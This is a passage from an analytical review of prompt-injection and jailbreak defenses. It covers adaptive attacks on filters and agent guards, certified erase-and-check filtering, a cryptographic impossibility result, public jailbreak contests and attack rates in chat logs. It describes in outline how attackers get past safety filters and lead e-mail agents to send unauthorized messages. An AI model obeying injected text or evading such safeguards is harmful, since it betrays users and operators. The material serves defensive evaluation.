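These attackers were well informed, since their search could use the filters' confidence scores. In the MELON experiments with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, though, most of the success didn't depend on inside knowledge. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew its design and code.

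### Success over many tries

A defense can block most requests and still fail to stop an attacker who keeps trying. With PIGuard and Gemini, the search reached 71% of its goals, although the median successful search failed 45 times before succeeding on its 46th query, a failure rate of 98%.

The tries were far from independent, since 29% of searches failed within 800 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, a median of 46 would imply a chance of about 1.5% per query, and almost every search would have succeeded. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests that this search works fairly quickly in some scenarios and would fail in others however long it continued. Nasr and colleagues expect that several searches per scenario would do better than one long one, because results vary a lot between runs. People attacking the same defenses in a public contest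 also succeeded where the search failed.

Adding a filter raised the median from 13 queries to between 21 and 46. This increase could help an operator who suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests, but it would do little against an attacker who can open new accounts or practice on a private copy of the filter.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks in one study

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive prompt injections against seven existing defenses. The adaptive attackers observed what the agent did after each try and revised the injected text. Four of the six adaptive methods had explicit limits of 80 to 260 queries per case.

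For each of the seven defenses, He and colleagues compared the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the best fixed attacks and 41.8% for the best adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

However, the two averages come from different sets of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases instead of the 420 they used for fixed attacks. They chose the 40 from cases where a simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt would probably succeed more often on such cases. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

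| Defense | Best fixed attack, 420 cases | Best adaptive attack, 40 cases | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 11.3 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 2.0 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 6.8 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 16.4 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 20.5 |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 24.0 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 26.3 |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 44.3 |

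The attack success rate rose by 11 points even with no defense to adapt to. Easier cases and generally stronger attacks probably explain part of the rise in the other rows too. The 44-point rise against PIGuard is much larger, but the choice of cases could in principle explain even that. The best fixed attack beat PIGuard in 24 of the 420 cases. If 20 of those 24 were among the 40 chosen cases, the fixed attack would also have succeeded in half of them. That much overlap is unlikely, and running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise comes from the choice of cases.

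Comparing defenses within the 40 cases avoids most of the problem. On those cases, the six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 32.1% of the time with no defense and 33.8% with PIGuard. On the 420 cases, five fixed attacks succeeded an average of 33.3% of the time with no defense and 3.3% with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore cut the success rate of the fixed attacks by about 90% but, as far as 40 cases can show, did not reduce that of the adaptive attacks.

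The adaptive attackers in this study were not especially strong. When the model had no defense, at least one fixed attack had succeeded on each of the 40 cases, but the best adaptive method succeeded on only 57.5% of them. Nasr and colleagues' search, with up to 800 queries, succeeded against a larger MetaSecAlign model in 96% of scenarios, compared with 25% in this study. The models and scenarios differ, but the gap suggests that the adaptive rates in the table are closer to a lower limit than to the worst case.

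### Defenses that withstood adaptive tests

He and colleagues also built their own defense, RETA, which did much better. They trained the agent on varied attacks from an automated attacker and rewarded it for checking each action against the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, the best adaptive attack succeeded against RETA in 3 of the 40 cases, compared with 10 against MetaSecAlign. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's true success rate against RETA is about 2% to 20%. An attacker who could use all six methods would have succeeded in 3 to 7 cases, depending on how much the methods' successes overlapped.

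Unlike RETA, the filter in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a threshold. The filter asks a language model to grade a prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign, and computes a score each time from the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely grades. It blocks the prompt if the combined score is above 50.

On six collections of published attacks, 0.11% of attempts succeeded with SelfGrader in place, compared with 9.98% without any filter. The unfiltered rate was already low because the target model, Llama-3-8B, refused most of the requests by itself, so the filter's own decisions are more informative. SelfGrader let through 2.5% of attack prompts, compared with 70% for LlamaGuard, and its false-alarm rate was 1.9%.

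Zhang and colleagues then tried attacks that use feedback from the filter. One attack searched for text that would make the filter allow a prompt. It got 47% of prompts past LlamaGuard and none past SelfGrader. LlamaGuard let through an even larger share of the fixed attacks, so the 47% is not evidence that the search was powerful.

Three other adaptive methods provide better evidence because they were effective against at least one filter. Their average success rate was 40 percentage points lower with SelfGrader than with LlamaGuard, so it must have been at least 40% with LlamaGuard, compared with 9% for the fixed attacks.

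The strength of this evidence for SelfGrader depends on what the attackers learned from each failure. Zhang and colleagues' threat model limits every attacker to a fixed number of rounds and includes black-box attackers who see only text. An attacker who could read SelfGrader's fine-grained score and had hundreds of tries would be a harder test.

PromptArmor defends agents against prompt injection by using an ordinary language model to find injected instructions and then deleting them. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the defense on 629 AgentDojo scenarios with four fixed attacks. At least one attack succeeded in 54.5% of scenarios against an undefended agent, and in less than 0.5% when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini served as the guard. With the older GPT-3.5 as the guard, the rate was 6.8%. The three stronger guards flagged less than 1% of clean data, so indiscriminate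 blocking can't explain their low rates.

Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor is also robust against attacks designed to circumvent it. Nasr and colleagues are skeptical of such evidence. They list PromptArmor among studies that used optimized attacks, and they say these attacks are typically generic methods not adapted to the defense. They did not attack PromptArmor themselves, so their criticism doesn't show that it would fail. In a demanding test, the attacker would learn whether the guard had deleted the planted text, and the attacker's search would target the guard and the agent together, since both read that text.

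### A guarantee with a stated range

Another way to deal with unknown attacks is to prove that a filter will stop every attack of a certain kind. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* with a method called erase-and-check. Its simplest form protects against attackers who add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful prompt.

The method needs an existing filter and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. The system runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these d + 1 versions.

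Suppose an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P. One of the versions the system checks has exactly those tokens removed, so it is P itself. If the filter flags P, the system blocks the attack, whatever the added tokens are and however long the attacker searched for them. The system's hit rate against all such suffixes is therefore at least the filter's hit rate on plain harmful prompts.

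Using Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified that their system detects 92% of the harmful prompts in the test, whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens an attacker adds. The system also correctly allowed 94% of safe prompts. A result on a fixed attack set gives no such guarantee for suffixes outside the set. How accurate the 92% is for other harmful prompts depends on how well the test prompts represent them.

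Protecting against longer suffixes takes more computation, because each extra token of length requires another run of the filter. Each run is also another chance to flag part of a harmless prompt, so false alarms tend to rise with d. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of versions, checking 21 versions could wrongly block up to 21% of safe prompts, although the real figure would be lower because the versions are so similar.

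Kumar and colleagues also cover attackers who insert a block of text anywhere in the prompt or scatter tokens throughout it. For a 50-token prompt with at most 20 added tokens, the system would have to check about 800 versions to protect against an inserted block and more than 47 trillion to protect against scattered tokens.

The guarantee covers suffixes of at most 20 tokens, and the 1,200 characters of padding that defeated the agent detectors would be roughly 300 tokens. It also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, because erasing tokens then never recovers a prompt that the filter is known to flag. Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues found were fluent text that presented the harmful action as a routine step, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

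### A theoretical limit on filtering

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no filter with limited computing power can distinguish from benign ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it and answer the request, but the filter does not, so the prompt looks benign to the filter.

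If a filter can't distinguish disguised attacks from the benign prompts they imitate, its hit rate on the attacks almost equals its false-alarm rate on those prompts at every threshold. Lowering the threshold to stop more of the attacks therefore blocks about the same additional share of the benign prompts.

The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The filter must have less computing time than the model, which is common in practice because operators want filters to be fast. One version of PromptGuard, for example, has only 86 million parameters. The model must also solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request. Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that every model behaves this way.

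A filter on the model's output could still catch a harmful answer written in plain language. But a second theorem by Ball and colleagues, also based on cryptographic assumptions, describes a setting where filtering outputs is computationally intractable too. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety and that the model's own judgment has to be part of the defense.

The theorems by Ball and colleagues are compatible with the guarantee for erase-and-check. That guarantee covers only attackers who add a few tokens to a prompt that the filter already recognizes as harmful, while Ball and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the whole prompt. Their theorems rule out a filter that works against every such attacker and for every model, but they don't predict how often attacks on any existing filter will succeed or how many tries they will take.

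## Evidence from public attack contests and deployed filters

Some of the largest tests of how many tries it takes to beat a filter are contests in which hundreds of people attack a live system for prize money. Contests provide little evidence about ordinary users, so developers also run filters on real traffic and measure how much of it the filters flag.

### Two contests against Anthropic's early filters

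In the first contest to test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

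Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants knew the system's architecture, could earn up to $15,000 per report, and for most of the contest could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

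None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so the choice of questions affected the result. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points by their length.

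The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and was aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They tested its robustness on a fixed set of generated jailbreaks, and the guarded system refused more than 95% of them. But the 183 participants who failed to find a universal jailbreak had attacked the prototype, not this version.

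In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The number who passed the first question was also 339, so the participant count probably leaves out people who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the demo, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. The conditions favored the attackers because an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the filter during the week, although it could do so in real use.

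### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar contests on four systems, again with eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. The table's last column gives the share of production traffic each system would refuse.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
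|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The contests also differed in the model behind the filter and, in some cases, in the questions and rewards. The results suggest that the final system is harder to break than the oldest, but do not establish by how much.

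Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours by the participants' own accounts. One attack did the same against the filter that reads prompt and answer together, and took 100 hours. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the system with a small filter followed by a larger one, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants also found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but the outside experts' success against the earlier system is a reason for caution about this one.

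### Why the contest and the production test are separate

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without affecting what users receive. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Unlike in the study by Sharma and colleagues, the contest result and the refusal rate come from the same system.

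The 0.05% is the share of all requests flagged, including any real attacks, so it is not exactly a false-alarm rate. But if attacks were a small part of the traffic, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%.

The contest doesn't supply a matching hit rate, because Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities per attempt, and many attempts that found none may have been harmless probes or requests the model would have refused anyway. So we can't use the two results to calculate the filter's precision in a flood.

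Neither test combined a flood of attacks with ordinary traffic. The contest had almost no ordinary users whose requests could be wrongly flagged, and the production traffic probably contained few attacks. Mixing the two streams wouldn't change the scores of a filter that judges each exchange separately, but separate tests can't show what happens when attacks and ordinary requests compete for the same computers and reviewers.

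### A prompt-injection contest with live filters

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest against a simulated e-mail assistant. Participants wrote an e-mail that the assistant might read while working for someone else. To succeed, the e-mail had to reach the model, get past any filter, and make the assistant send an unauthorized message with the right address and content. Participants knew which defenses they faced and learned after every try which of these steps had worked.

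Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions using 208,095 different prompts. In the first of two phases, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (0.8%) succeeded completely.

Most of the 99.2% of submissions that failed would have failed without a filter, because the assistant didn't do what the attacker wanted. About 24,400 submissions produced the right message, and the filters flagged 21,400 of them, or 88%. Some levels had no detection filter, so the flag rate on levels with one must have been higher.

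Getting past a filter also seemed to make attacks less effective. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19% of the flagged submissions, but only 4% of the unflagged ones. Some participants sent harmless e-mails to see how the filters reacted, which probably explains part of the difference.

The table compares three detection filters and a combination of all the defenses. The text classifier is Microsoft's Prompt Shield, and the judge is a language model instructed to look for injections. TaskTracker looks for signs inside a language model that an e-mail has changed its task. The share of teams is for GPT-4o-mini on the most complex type of e-mail task, in which the attacker also had to extract a figure from another e-mail. The number of tries is an average over all task types.

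| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Average failed tries before first success | Hit rate in a later replay | False alarms on 1,000 real e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| Language model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | not given | 99.8% | 10% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, but about a third of the teams that attacked it eventually succeeded. The replay included every first-phase e-mail that had triggered the e-mail tool, and participants had aimed many of them at other defenses. The teams that faced the judge could revise their e-mails until one got through.

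The average numbers of tries exclude teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. The number of tries also varied widely between teams. For the judge, the average was 506 and the standard deviation was 948, so some teams needed far fewer tries than the average and others needed thousands.

For the second phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defenses and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. The new attacks that triggered the tool were harder for the original text classifier, which caught 43% of them, down from 60%. They were easier for TaskTracker, which caught 90%, up from 76%.

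In the second phase, nobody beat the combination of all the defenses on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several defenses at once, so they can't say which change helped most. The second phase also had only a quarter as many submissions as the first. With its first-phase settings, the combination had flagged a tenth of ordinary e-mails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use.

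To count distinct strategies, they had a language model sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families, such as false claims of authority and social pressure. They did not check these families by hand.

### What successes per attempt measure

The success rate in a contest depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded. The organizers had asked for vendors' filters to be switched off, so both rates describe the models alone.

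An earlier Gray Swan contest raises the same problem. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 report on that contest, gives about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, so about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. It also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because it is based on user sessions rather than attempts.

Retries also affect the success rate. If a team fails 99 times and then finds an e-mail that works, its success rate is 1%. If it then sends the same e-mail to 20 similar targets and succeeds each time, the rate rises to 17.5%, although the team has discovered nothing new. A less skilled team that gives up after 99 failures lowers the contest's average success rate, although the filter is no safer.

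This kind of reuse was common in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers sorted all the attacks into 27 strategies, far fewer than the number of successes. They also warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

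The share of scenarios broken is more relevant to an attacker with one particular goal. Participants succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but they broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer the share of teams that eventually succeed, because it counts each team only once, however often it tries. That measure still depends on which teams choose to attack the harder defenses.

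Gray Swan has repeated its prompt-injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the success rate falls from one round to the next, the models may have improved, but the scenarios or participants may also have changed.

### The attack share in real logs

Estimates of how common attacks are in ordinary traffic often come from public chat logs, but most studies of these logs count messages that a toxicity filter flags. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected a million from a website where people try out and compare models. *ShareChat* (2025) covers several chatbot platforms.

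| Traffic | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, user messages | Flagged by OpenAI's moderation filter | 6.05% |
| WildChat, user messages | Flagged by Detoxify | 8.12% |
| WildChat, user messages | Flagged by both | 3.73% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations | Any message flagged by OpenAI's filter | 5.4% |
| ShareChat, user messages | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all traffic | Flagged by Anthropic's weapons filter | 0.05% |

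The moderation filter checks for content such as sex, harassment and violence, and 88.5% of the user messages it flagged in WildChat were sexual. Someone who openly asks for an erotic story isn't necessarily trying to get around a safeguard. A toxicity filter may also miss an attack such as a politely worded prompt injection.

Zhao and colleagues also counted 9,845 appearances of seven well-known jailbreak prompts, equal to about 0.4% of the 2.6 million exchanges in WildChat. OpenAI's filter flagged a share roughly sixteen times as large. The true share of jailbreaks must be higher than 0.4%, since people use many other prompts. In ToxicChat, human labelers found jailbreaks in 1.75% of messages.

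The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure includes every conversation with at least one flagged message, whether from the user or the model. Zheng and colleagues warn that the filter probably misses a lot of harmful content. The dataset's users may also be unusual. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these logs as evaluation sessions in which people probe models, often with adversarial prompts.

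The share of conversations with flagged messages can vary widely between models on the same website. Users wrote at least one flagged message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Zheng and colleagues found signs that some people had used scripts to submit many similar prompts, so a few heavy users may account for part of the difference.

Anthropic's figure is more recent and narrower, covering only attempts to get weapons information. Such attempts made up at most 0.1% of traffic if the company's filter caught at least half of them, but nobody has measured the filter's hit rate on that traffic.

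A detector's precision depends heavily on the assumed share of malicious requests. *PreAct-Bench* puts that share at 8% of real traffic, citing ToxicChat and WildChat, and calculates that a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 44%. If the share were 0.4%, the same detector's precision would be 3.5%.

### Floods as a load on staff and computers

A large flood can disrupt a service even if the filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The contests and log studies above don't provide figures for review queues, time-outs or suspended accounts, so most of the numbers below are invented examples.

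Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, its filter flags 5,000, and its staff can review 6,000. Attackers then send 100,000 extra requests in one day, and the filter flags 95% of them. These attacks are about 1% of the day's traffic, but they leave 94,000 cases unreviewed at the end of the day. With spare capacity for 1,000 cases a day, the staff need about three months to catch up, and benign users who appeal against a block wait behind the attacks. The operator can shorten the queue by grouping near-identical requests and reviewing a sample from each group, though this works less well when the attacks are varied.

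Computing capacity can also run short, especially when a filter that uses little compute forwards suspicious requests to one that uses much more. In the shadow deployment that Cunningham and colleagues ran, the first filter forwarded about 5.5% of traffic. If ordinary requests are forwarded at that rate, and attackers add four attacks for every ordinary request, all of which are forwarded, the first filter has five times as much work as before and the second has about 74 times as much. A developer who planned only for five times the traffic would be badly short of capacity at the second filter.

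If a filter can't answer in time, a system that "fails open" lets the request through, and one that "fails closed" blocks it. Suppose a filter has a 95% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and 10% of checks time out regardless of content. Failing open lowers the hit rate to 85.5%, while failing closed raises the false-alarm rate to 11.8%. Attackers may be able to cause more timeouts by sending requests that take unusually long to check.

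With two filters in sequence, a failure of the second need only affect the requests that the first one flags. If the second filter in Anthropic's system stopped working and the system blocked everything waiting for it, the system would refuse about 5.5% of ordinary traffic instead of 0.05%, but would still serve the rest. Letting the flagged requests through would spare ordinary users but remove the second check from the requests that most needed it.

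Operators can respond to users as well as to individual requests. Anthropic notes that in real use it could monitor people who repeatedly trigger its filter, investigate them and update the filter if it found a weakness. Such measures would matter most against attackers who can't easily open new accounts and who need hundreds of tries, as many of the teams facing the judge in LLMail-Inject did.

Automatic suspensions also catch innocent people. If 0.05% of benign requests are flagged at random, someone who sends 1,000 of them in a month has about a 1.4% chance of being flagged three or more times that month. Real false alarms are not random, however. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in their filter's false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemist would be more likely to lose an account than a typical user.

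Attackers may want the filter to block requests, since a flood that lowers the threshold also makes the filter block ordinary users. Anthropic's first prototype, a very strict filter, had a 44% refusal rate.

Prompt injection allows a more targeted version, because the attacker's text arrives in someone else's request. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize ten e-mails, and one contains an obvious injection. If the system blocks the whole request, the user loses all ten summaries. If it also counts the block against the user's account, a few more such e-mails could get the user suspended. The system can avoid this by removing only the flagged e-mail and not penalizing the user for text that came from outside. But an attacker who can add text to legitimate content, such as a shared document or a long e-mail thread, could still get that content removed.
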